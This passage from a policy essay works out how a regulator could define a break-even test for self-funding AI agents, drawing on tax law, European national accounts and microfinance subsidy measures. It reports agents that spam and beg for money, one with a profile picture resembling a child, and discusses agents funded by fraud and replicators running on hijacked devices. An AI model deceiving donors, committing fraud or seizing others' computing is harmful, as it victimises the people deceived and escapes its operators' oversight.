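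Many copies may not last long enough to have a year of accounts. The median server life was 60 days in the EternalSeedBox run with income, so a one-year test would have missed most servers. A long period therefore works better for a lineage or a group of wallets than for individual copies.

Combining accounts can also make a shorter period more reliable. If ten copies of the losing program have independent results, 30 days of their combined accounts contain as much evidence as 300 days of one copy's. The chance that the accounts show a profit over 30 days is 39% for one copy, 19% for ten and about 0.3% for a hundred. Evidence about a fast-growing lineage would therefore accumulate faster and faster.

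Combining the accounts of several copies averages out luck only to the extent that their results are independent. A hundred copies that all buy the same cryptocurrency will gain and lose together, so their combined accounts may provide little more information than one copy's would. Freelance agents with different customers would be more independent, but if they all used Upwork, a change to its rules could affect them all at once.

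### Margins, rolling totals and repeated results

A drafter who can't wait a year could require a safety margin. In a 30-day test, counting only profits of $300 or more would cut the losing program's chance of triggering the test from 39% to 5%, but the program that makes $2 a day would then trigger it only 14% of the time. A more cautious drafter could instead include any agent unless it lost $300 or more. That would include the profitable program 95% of the time and the losing one 86% of the time. A margin lets the drafter choose which mistake to make more often, but 30 days of accounts would still be too little evidence to tell the two programs apart reliably.

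Another option is a rolling total, which covers, for example, the latest 90 days and moves forward every day. It avoids an arbitrary starting date and reflects changes sooner than an annual total does. But each new check is another opportunity for a program to show a profit by luck. The losing program has a 32% chance of showing a profit over any particular 90 days, and at least a 78% chance of doing so at some point during a year of daily checks.

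Requiring three profitable 30-day periods in a row helps somewhat. The losing program has only a 6% chance of making a profit in all three periods of any given run, but a 36% chance of achieving such a run at some point in twelve periods. The program that makes $2 a day has a 79% chance over the same twelve periods. A test based on a single annual total would be more accurate for both programs, since the losing one would have a 17% chance of passing and the profitable one an 83% chance. However, the three-in-a-row rule can give an answer after 90 days.

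### Three profitable years out of five

US tax law uses results from several years to help decide whether someone is running a business or has a hobby, because the law limits the deductions people can claim for activities they don't carry on for profit. Section 183 of the tax code, printed in govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, creates a presumption of a profit motive if an activity's gross income exceeded its deductions in at least three of the five tax years ending with the current one. The tax authority can try to prove otherwise.

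Two profitable years out of seven are enough for an activity that consists mainly of breeding, training, showing or racing horses. According to an appeals court opinion on Justia, Congress made this exception because a horse breeder runs a "long-cycle operation of recognized uncertainty". The same reasoning would support different periods for an agent that collects steady monthly fees and one that earns its income from rare windfalls.

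In the invented example, a three-of-five-years rule would be accurate, including the losing program about 4% of the time and the profitable one about 96% of the time. But it would take at least three years, which is far too long for a fast-growing lineage. Using 30-day periods instead of years would remove most of the benefit, because the losing program would then meet the rule 30% of the time.

Tax authorities also have to decide which results to combine before they can count profitable years. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Activities not engaged in for profit* describes a farmer who makes a profit from cattle in 1971, starts breeding horses on the same land in 1972, and makes a small profit from the horses in 1973. If the two are separate activities, the horses have only one profitable year and the presumption does not apply to them. If they are a single activity, it has two profitable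 years, and the presumption covers both cattle and horses. The regulation still contains the older rule, under which two profitable years out of five were enough, but the statute now requires three. An agent that made money from freelance work last year and trades cryptocurrency this year would raise much the same question.

The tax rules treat the number of profitable years as evidence, and a replication threshold could do the same. An activity with fewer than three profitable years isn't automatically a hobby. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Activity not engaged in for profit defined*, officials consider the reasons for the losses and make allowances for start-up costs and for bad luck such as fire, theft or a depressed market. If the losses are large, an occasional small profit usually isn't enough to show that the activity is run for profit. A regulator could likewise give little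 weight to an agent's one profitable month.

But the tax presumption concerns a person's motive, and someone drilling for oil may sincerely want a profit while having little chance of one. A self-funding test concerns whether income covers costs, regardless of intent. The incentives are also reversed, because a taxpayer usually wants to qualify as a profit-seeking business, while an agent's operator would usually want to stay below break-even.

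### How long the money will last

A runway test would catch agents that pay their expenses from savings, which a test of past results misses. It would apply to any agent with a runway of more than, say, twelve months.

The calculation should include more than the agent's wallet balance, because an agent that had paid its bills two years in advance could keep running with an empty wallet. Dogariu and Pouwelse count a server's prepaid days, its credit with the hosting marketplace, and the extra days its Bitcoin could buy. The calculation should exclude money that a developer can take back, since an agent that relies on that money still depends on the developer.

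*ClawCoin* (2026) points out that the same balance pays for different amounts of work as the price of computing changes. At $10 a day, a year of inference costs $3,650 at today's prices. If the price fell steadily at the 13-fold annual rate that Epoch AI has estimated, the same work would cost about $1,310. About $1,420 would pay for it indefinitely, because each year would cost a thirteenth as much as the one before. The agent would have to keep switching to cheaper models, and it would also pay for hosting and accounts, which may not get cheaper as quickly. Even so, a test that used today's prices could badly underestimate how long an agent can last.

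A runway test counts savings but ignores earnings, which is the opposite of the problem with a test of past results. An agent that earns $12 a day, spends $10 and holds $5 has a runway of half a day, yet it might continue for years. A good average doesn't guarantee survival either. The program that makes an average of $2 a day, with a standard deviation of $40, has more than a one-in-four chance of eventually going broke if it starts with $500, and it needs about $1,200 to reduce that chance to 5%. Whether an agent can do without a sponsor depends on both its earnings and its savings.

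Accountants already combine the two when they judge whether a company is a going concern, or able to stay in business. The IFRS Foundation's *Going concern* (2025) explains that managers must look at least twelve months beyond the end of the accounting period, and that they consider current and expected profits, when debts fall due, and where replacement funding might come from. They must also account for events after the period ends. If Agent A made a profit last year but Upwork banned it in January, a going-concern assessment would take the ban into account, even though last year's results would still be positive.

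The American rules are similar. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2415*, auditors consider whether there is substantial doubt that the company can continue for up to one year after the date of its accounts. But managers look one year ahead from the day they issue the accounts. The Center for Audit Quality's *Going concern management and auditor responsibilities* lists what managers weigh, including the funds needed to keep operating, given the company's finances, its obligations and the cash it expects to receive. For an agent, this is close to asking how long its runway is with likely earnings included.

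Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor may confirm that somebody else has promised to support the company, and a firm promise can help the company count as a going concern. A self-funding test would have to change this part of the standard so that the regulator leaves out any promise of support from an agent's sponsor.

Agent A's engineer would also have a reason to make the forecast gloomy, and might predict that the customers were about to leave. Company managers normally have the opposite incentive because they want to avoid a warning about their survival, so auditors check whether their plans are too optimistic. The PCAOB standard doesn't hold auditors responsible for predicting the future, and a company's failure within the year doesn't prove that the audit was bad. A regulator who borrowed the twelve-month assessment would get a reasoned judgment about whether an agent can keep going,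 with much the same room for error.

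## Deciding which receipts count as revenue

Once a regulator has chosen the accounts and the period, it has to decide which incoming money counts as revenue. Suppose Agent A is running alone again and receives $1,400 in its wallet over 30 days. Clients pay $820 for programming, strangers pay $280 for a crypto token it created, and other strangers send $300 as gifts.

How much of this counts as revenue depends on whether the test is meant to measure an agent's ability to make money by offering things people want or its ability to pay its bills without a sponsor. A stranger's gift is weak evidence of earning ability, but it pays for a server just as well as a client's money does. Qu and colleagues don't separate the two, because R in their break-even condition is the agent's "total revenue".

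### How official statistics separate sales from support

European statisticians face a similar problem when they decide whether a state-controlled body, such as a railway company, is a business or part of the government. The decision affects official government debt figures. The European System of Accounts (European Union, 2013) treats such a body as a "market producer" only if its sales cover at least half of its costs over several years. Private companies don't have to meet this test because the rules presume that they charge market prices.

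Sales exclude anything the body makes for its own use, and any government payments that other producers doing the same activity don't also receive. The UK's statistics office, ONS (2025), adds that a subsidy must depend on the quantity of output to count. A payment per passenger that every bus company could claim would count as sales, but a lump-sum grant or a payment to cover losses would not. A company paid per passenger has to attract passengers to get the money, whereas one whose losses the government covers gets more when it does badly.

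The same rule works for agents. If an online platform pays every agent $1 for each picture that a user downloads, the dollar is revenue, but a $5 welcome credit given to every new agent is seed money.

The 50% threshold is less useful than the rules for sorting receipts, and a drafter could borrow those rules without it. A railway that covers 60% of its costs from tickets passes the European test, but somebody else still has to pay the other 40%, so an agent in that position would have a sponsor. The IMF's *GFSM 2014 update Proposed Recommendations Document* (2026) also reports that the precise definition of sales is uncertain, and that those consulted generally found the 50% threshold suitable but insufficient by itself.

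### Pay for work and product sales

Money from clients and customers should count under both tests. The difficulty is how much of it to count.

Suppose a client pays Agent A $520 for a website, and Agent A spends $500 of that on a license for photographs. Inference, hosting and accounts for the job cost another $60, so the agent loses $40. But the proposed break-even test subtracts only those last three costs, so using gross receipts would show a surplus of $460. Revenue should therefore be net of anything the agent buys to pass on to a customer, which makes it $20 here.

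Revenue should, by contrast, include Upwork's commission and so equal the full price the client paid. The commission is already counted as an account cost, so leaving it out of revenue would subtract it twice.

Sometimes the agent only passes on someone else's money. When one body makes a payment for another, using the other's money, the European Commission's *General Features and Basic Principles*, a chapter of the same accounting system, assigns the payment only to the second body's accounts. If the client had sent Agent A $500 to forward to the photographer, none of it would have been Agent A's revenue.

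The European rules record output when it is produced, even if the customer pays earlier or later. Under this rule, a client who pays $300 in advance for three months of maintenance would add $100 to revenue each month. Without it, an operator could keep an agent below break-even in a particular month by asking clients to pay a week late.

### Trading gains and paper wealth

An agent that buys $1,000 of bitcoin and sells it for $1,010 has made $10. Counting the whole $1,010 as revenue would repeat the mistake with the photographs, because the purchase price isn't one of the three costs either. For the same reason, trading losses have to be subtracted from revenue, or the calculation would leave them out.

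It is harder to decide whether to count gains on assets the agent hasn't sold. Suppose it buys two coins for $500 each, and one rises to $700 while the other falls to $300. Its total wealth hasn't changed. If the test counts only realised gains, which come from completed sales, the agent can report a $200 gain by selling the first coin or a $200 loss by selling the second. An operator who wanted to avoid the threshold would have the agent sell the second coin and keep the first.

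The European rules don't help much here because they exclude holding gains, which come from owning something while its price changes. Under the European Union regulation, the 50% test is generally not relevant to bodies that manage assets, because they earn part of their money this way. A program could pay its bills for years from rising coin prices without any sales.

A break-even test would do better to count paper gains and losses on assets that are easy to sell, such as bitcoin, using the price at the end of the period. For an obscure token, the quoted price can be very misleading. Many new tokens trade through an automated pool that holds some tokens and some money, and keeps the product of the two amounts constant. If the pool holds T tokens and D dollars, someone who sells n tokens receives, before fees,

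D × n / (T + n)

Suppose the pool holds 1 million tokens and $10,000, so the quoted price is one cent. An agent with 4 million tokens has $40,000 on paper, but if it sold them all to the pool, it would get $8,000. The regulator should use the $8,000 figure.

Tokens that an agent issues itself are even more misleading. An agent can create a billion tokens for almost nothing, sell one to a copy of itself for a dollar, and appear to hold about a billion dollars in assets. Any of its own tokens that it hasn't sold should count as zero.

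Money that outsiders pay for an agent's tokens is a real receipt, but whether it counts as revenue depends on what the buyers got. If each token entitles its holder to an hour of programming, the agent has sold its work in advance. If each token carries a share of future profits, the buyers are investors. Many tokens carry no rights, and people buy them hoping to resell them at a higher price.

It seems better to leave sales of tokens that give buyers no rights out of a test of earning ability. Demand for such tokens tends to come in short bursts, and a burst shows little about what the agent can earn next month. Someone could argue that the token is a product like a trading card and that finding buyers takes skill, which is a reasonable point about an agent that sells tokens steadily for a long time. A test of independence should include these sales, because the agent can spend the money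 and no single buyer can take it back.

### The wealth of Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, the best-known rich AI system, got its money in ways that are hard to classify. It is a chatbot that posts jokes and musings on the social network X. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, built it on an openly available language model. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it about $50,000 in bitcoin.

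Later that year someone launched a joke cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, as a tribute to the bot. Truth Terminal promoted it eagerly, and The Information reports that the combined value of all GOAT coins passed $500 million within ten days. CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with Ayrey, puts the bot's own allocation at over $1 million. Daily Dot described a wallet worth nearly half a million dollars, funded by donations from memecoin traders.

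Sources describe even Andreessen's payment differently. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) presents it as a grant, The Information calls it a gift, and Daily Dot an investment. A regulator would need to know whether Andreessen received anything in return, such as a claim on later income. If he didn't, the payment was a gift, regardless of what the parties called it.

The GOAT coins are harder to classify. Traders who gave coins to the bot might have been making a gift or paying for publicity. If they were paying for publicity, the coins were payment for work, but only at their value on the day they arrived. If they were worth $1,000 then and $1 million a few weeks later, the bot would have earned $1,000 from advertising and made a paper gain of $999,000 on a coin whose price might collapse if the bot tried to sell.

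Under a strict test of earning ability, the bot might therefore have almost no revenue, while under a test of independence it would have plenty. If the bot cost $50 a day to run, which is a high guess for one chatbot, Andreessen's bitcoin alone would have paid for 1,000 days.

Truth Terminal had enough money to do without a sponsor, but it still had a human operator. According to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*, Ayrey has acknowledged that the bot is only semi-autonomous and often relies on human discretion. In the CIP interview, he describes choosing among the continuations the model produces.

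### Gifts, begging and the iLands agents

iLands is a platform where people set up agents that look for paid work and spend what they earn on their own computing. In September 2026 its agents filled the inboxes of journalists and academics. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes offers to do research for about $25, and Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, lists a $20 fact-check among the services on offer. Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness, told Koebler of roughly 40 emails in a week. Most asked for money, either as a donation or as pay for work.

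Some emails mixed a sales pitch with an appeal for sympathy. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, quotes an agent called Yun, which had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 from outside the platform. Yun pitched articles but also mentioned that its listing had received no orders in 26 days and that every action drained its budget. Tangermann points out that a publication wanting AI-written articles could get them free from ChatGPT. An editor who paid Yun $20 would probably be acting out of sympathy.

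The European accounts handle this by partitioning, which splits one payment into two kinds. If a similar article would cost $1 elsewhere, Yun's $20 would count as $1 of sales and $19 of gifts. A regulator could do this for a few large payments, but nobody will do it for thousands of $20 ones. A test of independence mostly avoids the problem, since it counts the whole $20 whether it is a sale or a gift.

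On iLands, $20 from a stranger would keep an average agent running for about another 87 days, based on figures in a statement by the platform's founder, Kaixin Tang, that Smith (2026) reposted. The platform charges agents in its own tokens, and about 1,000 tokens buy $1 of computing. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, or $3 to $10, and the average agent spends about 230 a day, so the starting balance would last 13 to 43 days. Tang says the company still covers much of the cost of computing, so even an agent that pays its own bill in full may have a sponsor. The next question is what price to put on costs, given that subsidy.

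The platform also shows how money can circulate without making a group self-sufficient. Tang counts more than 27,000 agents, which at 23 cents a day each would together spend about $6,200 a day. If they sold services only to each other, some would appear profitable, but the group would still need $6,200 a day from elsewhere. One email to Koebler offered a story tip that agents were selling and "almost nobody's buying".

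Gifts are evidence of independence only if they come from enough people. If 30 strangers give Agent A $10 each, none of them can stop it by withdrawing support, whereas one admirer who sends all $300 is a sponsor. A drafter could cap the amount that counts from any one giver, for example at $30 in 30 days. The strangers' gifts would then count in full, but only $30 of the admirer's would. An admirer could evade the cap by splitting the money across ten wallets, which whoever traces the payments would have to detect.

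One objection to counting gifts at all is that donors may soon stop giving, especially if thousands of agents are asking. Customers can disappear too, so the period over which revenue is measured has to account for both risks.

### Money from the operator and from other copies

Payments from the operator need almost the opposite treatment from gifts. Suppose the engineer who runs Agent A pays it $500 for a logo that any freelancer would have designed for $30. A test of earning ability should count $30, the logo's market value, and treat the other $470 as support. A test of independence should exclude the whole $500, because the question is whether Agent A could carry on without the engineer.

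Official statisticians use competition to tell a real customer from a supporter. The ONS classified the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads, as a non-market producer because it supplies only the government, which chose it without competition. The Crown Commercial Service, a public purchasing body, met the test because the customers whose levy provides most of its money could go elsewhere. If Agent A's engineer had invited bids and Agent A's bid had been the best, its price would be good evidence of what the work was worth.

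Payments between copies cancel out when the regulator combines their accounts, so two copies that paid each other $1,000 a day for "advice" would add nothing to revenue under either test. The European Commission text also allows such payments to cancel out, but the 50% test normally applies to each member of a group separately.

A body that only serves its own group is an exception. Glasgow Security Services earned all of its revenue by guarding the property of Glasgow City Council's departments and related organizations, so the ONS treated it as part of the body that controlled it. A copy that only checks other copies' code is in much the same position, and its fees shouldn't make it count as self-funding, even at market rates.

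### Loans and investment

A loan isn't revenue, because the agent has to pay it back. Borrowing $500 adds $500 to the agent's wallet and $500 to its debts. The loan does lengthen the agent's runway, so a separate runway test should take it into account.

A lender may have nobody to sue if an agent doesn't repay a loan. A sponsor could also call its support a loan and never ask for repayment. If the lender forgives the debt, a regulator should treat the amount as a gift from that lender, or as support if the lender is the operator. The official European test is stricter, and forgiven debts usually don't affect its result.

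Investors expect something for their money, such as a share of the profits or a say in how the agent operates, but not repayment on a fixed date. This makes them more like sponsors than customers. Their money should not count as revenue, but it should count toward the agent's runway unless they can withdraw it.

### Prizes and the proceeds of fraud

Many prizes are pay for work. A software company may offer a "bug bounty" to anyone who reports a security flaw, and an agent that collects one has done a job at a published price. Prize money from a programming contest is similar, though less regular. A lottery win shows no earning ability, but it pays for servers, so it should count only in a test of independence.

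Fraud is more contentious. The European accounts include illegal production as long as everyone involved takes part willingly, so they count a drug sale but not a theft. By the same reasoning, fraud wouldn't count either, because the victims don't know what they are agreeing to.

This makes sense for statisticians, who want to measure what an economy produces, but it would be a strange way to decide which agents are dangerous. An agent that paid for its servers by cheating people would appear unable to support itself, while an honest agent with the same income would face the new duty. Both tests should therefore count the proceeds of fraud, minus anything the agent has had to return. The money would still be unlawful, and the police could still seize it.

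The boundary between fraud and begging is awkward. Yun identified itself as an AI agent in its email, but Tangermann found that its profile picture looked like an AI-generated child. If a donor sends $20 knowing that Yun is a program, the money is a gift, and a test of earning ability doesn't count it. The same test does count $20 from a donor who believes Yun is a real child, even though that money may have been obtained by fraud. A test of independence treats both payments the same way.

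### Agent A's 30 days

The table applies these arguments to each kind of receipt.

| Receipt | Test of earning ability | Test of independence |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for work, product sales | Count, less purchases passed on to the customer | Same |
| Trading gains | Count, less losses | Same |
| Own tokens without rights, sold to outsiders | Leave out | Count |
| Own tokens, unsold | Leave out | Leave out |
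| Gifts from strangers | Leave out | Count, up to a limit per giver |
| Prizes | Count if won by skill | Count |
| Loans and investment | Leave out | Leave out |
| Payments from the operator | Count up to the market price of the work | Leave out |
| Payments from other copies | Leave out | Leave out |
| Proceeds of fraud | Count, less money returned | Same |

We assume that Agent A's clients have no connection with its engineer, that the agent bought nothing to pass on to them, and that its token carries no rights. No donor gave more than $30.

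| Receipts over 30 days | Amount | Earning ability | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | $820 | $820 | $820 |
| Sales of its own token | $280 | $0 | $280 |
| Gifts from strangers | $300 | $0 | $300 |
| Total | $1,400 | $820 | $1,400 |

If Agent A's costs for the 30 days are above $820 but no more than $1,400, it is self-funding under the test that counts gifts and token sales but not under the other. Since the main argument for a break-even test is that it identifies agents that no longer need a sponsor, $1,400 is the better figure. But $580 of that came from gifts and token sales, so a regulator that expected Agent A to keep going would have to believe the agent could raise that much again next month.

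## Deciding which costs count and at what price

Agent A took in $1,400 over its 30 days, of which $820 came from clients. Its costs for that period would be $690 if the regulator uses the price the agent paid for inference, or $1,500 if the regulator uses the price on the provider's website.

### The five costs in the inequality

In full, the break-even condition that Qu and colleagues propose divides an agent's operating cost into five parts:

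E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

C_inf covers inference. C_tool covers outside tools, such as a search service or a second AI model. C_cloud covers rented computing and storage, or hosting. C_tx covers fees on cryptocurrency transactions. C_retry covers failures, such as model calls that produced nothing useful.

The retry term is better suited to forecasting an agent's costs than to accounting for what it has already spent. Suppose one attempt at a job costs $4 in inference and works half the time. The agent needs two attempts per finished job on average, so the retry term raises the forecast from $4 to $8. The provider's invoice already includes the failed attempts, so a regulator who added a retry cost to it would count them twice.

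Calls to a second model raise a similar problem because they could go under either inference or tools. A test based on past bills should count each bill once, under either heading.

### Costs the inequality leaves out

Account costs such as Upwork's commission don't fit neatly under any of the five terms, so the proposed break-even test lists them separately. Tools and transaction fees can go under the same heading.

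Account costs should also include replacing accounts that platforms ban. Suppose an Upwork account lasts four months on average and a new one costs $60. The agent would pay nothing in most months and $60 in the month after a ban. Counting $15 every month better reflects the cost of staying in business.

Banks treat bad loans this way, setting money aside before borrowers default, and the amount can determine whether they report a profit. Morduch (1999), in *The role of subsidies in microfinance*, studied Grameen Bank, which makes small loans to poor households in Bangladesh. Grameen reported total profits of $1.5 million for 1985 to 1996, after setting aside $22.9 million for bad loans. Morduch calculates that if Grameen had set aside a modest 3.5% of outstanding loans each year, the total would have been $49.4 million and the bank would have lost $17.8 million.

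Unpaid human help is harder to price. Agent A's engineer may spend an evening a week logging it back in, solving CAPTCHAs and checking its work before a client sees it. If the engineer doesn't charge for this, it won't appear in the agent's accounts. Rosenberg (2009), in *Measuring Results of Microfinance Institutions*, corrects for donated goods and labor, such as a manager who works for free, by adding the difference between the market cost and what the lender paid to the lender's expenses. Rosenberg warns that lenders usually report this figure themselves and that outsiders struggle to verify it. An agent's operator would often have a reason to exaggerate it, because more reported hours of help would keep the agent below break-even.

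Some help has a market price. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform where agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world. But if Agent A can work only because the engineer passes identity checks in person, and nobody else would do that for pay, the agent depends on the engineer no matter how much it earns.

Repaying seed money isn't a running cost, just as receiving it wasn't revenue. Interest on a loan is a running cost, because the agent has to pay it for as long as it owes the money.

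Taxes on sales or purchases can affect whether an agent breaks even, but a tax on profits can't, because an agent with no profit owes nothing. Microfinance accounting makes a similar distinction. *Definitions of Selected Financial Terms, Ratios, and Adjustments for Microfinance* (2003), from CGAP, a group that works to improve financial services for the poor, gives taxes on profits their own line but puts value-added tax on purchases under operating expenses.

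The calculation can exclude the cost of training the underlying model, because Agent A doesn't have to pay for training to keep running, except through the price of its tokens. The excluded cost may be enormous. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though not all of that was for training. If an agent regularly paid to retrain its own model, retraining would count as one of its running costs.

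### Agent A at two prices

Agent A paid $540 for inference. The list price for the same tokens was $1,350, but the engineer's employer buys inference in bulk at a 60% discount and lets the agent use its account.

| | At the price paid | At list price |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | $540 | $1,350 |
| Hosting | $60 | $60 |
| Accounts and fees | $90 | $90 |
| Total cost | $690 | $1,500 |
| Result on $820 from clients | $130 gain | $680 loss |
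| Result on all $1,400 | $710 gain | $100 loss |

Whether or not gifts and token sales count as revenue, the agent breaks even at the price it paid for inference but not at list price.

The engineer also spent six hours helping. Counting that time at $25 an hour adds $150 in costs and turns the $130 gain into a $20 loss. Any wage above about $21.67 an hour would produce a loss.

Cash payments are easier to check than market prices because each one leaves a receipt, and they show whether the agent is about to run out of money. But if only cash payments count, a sponsor could make almost any agent look self-funding by paying its largest bill directly. Valuing everything the agent uses at market prices prevents this, but it also counts expenses the agent never had.

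If the test is meant to find agents that can do without a sponsor, the regulator should use the price an agent would pay if its sponsor withdrew. Agent A would lose the employer's discount along with the engineer, so its inference should count at $1,350. If the provider gave the same discount to anyone willing to wait a few hours for an answer, the inference should count at $540. The European rule for counting subsidies as sales follows the same principle.

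Agent A lost $250, counting all its receipts, inference at list price and the engineer's time. This may still overstate its dependence, because an agent that lost its discount would probably look for a cheaper model. If a model at half the list price could do the same jobs equally well, Agent A would have gained $425 instead. To find out, the regulator would have to test the cheaper model on the agent's jobs, and doing this for every freelance programming agent would be a heavy burden.

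### Free, flat-rate and stolen computing

Many agents don't buy inference by the token, so it is less obvious what price to use.

On iLands, the average agent pays 23 cents a day, which covers only part of the cost of its computing. Suppose the company pays another 77 cents. An agent that earned 30 cents a day would cover its own 23 cents, but it would lose 70 cents a day if it had to pay the full dollar. The company is in effect a sponsor, so its subsidy should count as one of the agent's costs.

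A price of zero is reasonable, however, for a small free allowance that several unconnected providers offer to everyone. An agent that stays within the allowance could switch to another provider if one stopped offering it. That price wouldn't apply to a growing lineage, because if an allowance supports one copy, a thousand copies need a thousand free accounts, and providers have good reason to prevent that.

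Flat-rate subscriptions can create an even larger gap between cash costs and list prices. Morph's *Claude Code Max* (2026), a blog post from a software vendor, estimates that a developer who gives Anthropic's Opus model 15 to 20 coding tasks a day would pay $1,800 to $3,000 a month by the token but $200 on a flat-rate plan. An agent that did the same work and earned $1,000 a month would gain $800 if its costs were counted at the subscription price, but lose at least $800 if they were counted at the per-token price.

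The subscription fee is the better figure as long as the agent could buy the plan itself, because any customer can pay that price. Chen (2026), who claims in *Is Claude Max Worth It for Developers?* to be an AI running on a $100 plan, is trying to earn enough to pay for it. Inference costs such an agent $100 a month, however many tokens it uses within the plan's limits.

The agent's cost is harder to determine when it shares a plan. Suppose the engineer pays $200 a month and uses four fifths of the allowance for other work, while the agent uses the rest. The agent's share by usage is $40, but letting it use the plan adds nothing to the bill. Without the engineer, the agent would need its own plan, so the test should count the full $200, or the price of a smaller plan if that would be enough.

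The provider can also change what a subscription includes. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) states that agents running under a customer's plan draw on its usage limits. Anthropic had announced changes to this arrangement but paused them in June 2026. If a provider started charging these agents by the token, many might immediately fall below break-even.

An agent with its own hardware pays most of its costs at the start. Suppose it runs a free model on a $3,600 computer that lasts three years and uses $30 of electricity a month. It spends $3,630 in the first month and $30 in each later month. Spreading the purchase over three years gives a cost of $130 a month, including electricity, which is a better guide to whether the agent can afford a replacement. If the computer belongs to the engineer, the regulator should instead count the rent for a similar machine,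 since the engineer can take the computer back.

Computing on hijacked machines costs the agent nothing. If the agent also earns nothing, like the replicators on household devices, its revenue equals its costs and it would count as self-funding on a literal reading of the test. If the computing were counted at market prices, the agent would fail, even though it needs no sponsor's money. A price of zero is therefore right for a test of independence, since the victims aren't sponsors, but a regulator learns very little from the result. It would be simpler to write a separate rule for agents that run on stolen computing and apply it whether or not they make money.

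### How microfinance separates profit from independence

Microfinance lenders make small loans to people ordinary banks tend not to serve. Many receive grants, cheap loans or free office space, so analysts have long had to work out which lenders could survive without help. The analysts use two main ratios, which closely match Agent A's two sets of accounts.

Operational self-sufficiency compares a lender's operating revenue with the costs in its own accounts. At 100%, the lender breaks even. Financial self-sufficiency also counts the costs that the lender would have had without subsidies. CGAP explains that these added costs are hypothetical and don't appear in normal financial statements. The choice of costs also matters for Agent A, whose client revenue covers 119% of its cash costs but only 55% of its costs at list price.

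In Rosenberg's example, a lender has a profit of $200,000. It pays no rent for branch offices that would normally cost $100,000, and loans at below-market interest save it another $500,000. Inflation reduces the value of its money by $50,000. After these corrections, the profit becomes a loss of $450,000, and the lender's financial self-sufficiency is 91.7%.

The difference was much larger at Grameen. Morduch estimates that the bank received effective subsidies of about $175 million over the 12 years in which it reported profits of $1.5 million. With so many of the bank's inputs subsidized, Morduch writes, "it is not clear what 'profit' really means". The profit an agent reports is just as unclear when somebody else pays for most of its inference.

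The economist Jacob Yaron proposed a more direct measure in *Assessing Development Finance Institutions* (1992), which argues that conventional accounts miss much of the subsidy that keeps such lenders going. Yaron's subsidy dependence index is the percentage by which a lender would have to raise its interest rate to manage without subsidies. A result above zero means that it still needs help. Rosenberg gives the calculation in two steps:

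S = A(m − c) + (E × m − P) + K

SDI = S / (LP × i)

S is the yearly subsidy. A is the amount the lender has borrowed on easy terms, c is the interest rate it pays on that debt, and m is the market rate, so A(m − c) is the interest it saves. E is the lender's own capital, P is its reported profit, and K is any other subsidy, such as free office space. LP is the value of its loans and i is their average yield, so LP × i is the interest it earns from borrowers.

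For an agent, the equivalent is how much it would have to raise its prices. Agent A saves $810 on inference and makes a profit of $130 from clients, so it still needs a subsidy of $680. Dividing this by the $820 that clients paid gives an index of 83%. Counting the engineer's time as another $150 of subsidy raises the index to 101%, so Agent A would have to about double its prices without losing any clients. The index is more informative than a yes or no because it distinguishes an agent close to independence, at 2%, from one that isn't, at 200%.

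The term E × m counts a lender's use of its own capital as a cost, as if it had to pay investors a market return. The index accounts for capital more fully than the financial self-sufficiency ratio, which corrects only for inflation. Yaron and Manos (2007) find that that ratio often underestimates dependence on subsidies. In *How To Measure The Subsidy Received By A Development Finance Institution*, Schreiner (1997) argues that even the index is too low, because past subsidies are like capital whose use has a cost over time. Schreiner adds that a corrected index would suit any subsidized organization.

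A break-even test for agents should probably leave out the charge for a return on seed money. Microfinance donors include this charge because they want to know whether a lender could attract commercial investors and grow. An agent that already has $10,000 of seed money can keep running without paying anyone a return on it. At 10% a year, the charge would add $82 to its costs over 30 days and could make a self-sufficient agent fail the test.

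Microfinance analysts also disagree about which market price to use. Morduch assumes that Grameen would have had to borrow at 10.3% in 1996 without subsidies, and calculates that it would have needed to charge about 33% on its general loans to break even. At a borrowing rate of 15.3%, it would have needed to charge at least 40%. Morduch also points out that holding Grameen's borrowing constant overstates the burden, since a bank facing higher rates would probably borrow less. Agent A could similarly switch to a cheaper model, so a rule should specify which price list applies and when a substitute counts.

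### The effect of falling prices

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of AI performance falls 13-fold a year, which could take Agent A past break-even within months. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) puts the same fall at about 47% a quarter. In its most striking example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

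Suppose Agent A pays list price, always uses the cheapest model that can do its current work, and keeps the same clients and other costs. If inference for that work gets cheaper at Epoch AI's rate, Agent A's 30-day results change as follows.

| Time from now | Inference | Total cost | Result on $820 | Result on $1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $1,350 | $1,500 | $680 loss | $100 loss |
| 3 months | $711 | $861 | $41 loss | $539 gain |
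| 6 months | $374 | $524 | $296 gain | $876 gain |
| 1 year | $104 | $254 | $566 gain | $1,146 gain |

The agent would break even after about 100 days on client revenue alone, and after only 11 days if all its receipts count.

Other estimates of the price decline differ. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, while CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* puts the decline at about 30-fold. Agent A would break even on client revenue after 159 days if prices fell 5-fold a year, and after 75 days if they fell 30-fold.

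How fast costs fall also depends on the work. Roodman and Bye find that costs fall 16- to 19-fold a year for math problems but 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles. Costs fall about 75-fold a year when models first reach a given score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) bases its full estimate on five benchmarks covering math, science and games of skill, so none directly measures the price of a freelance web page.

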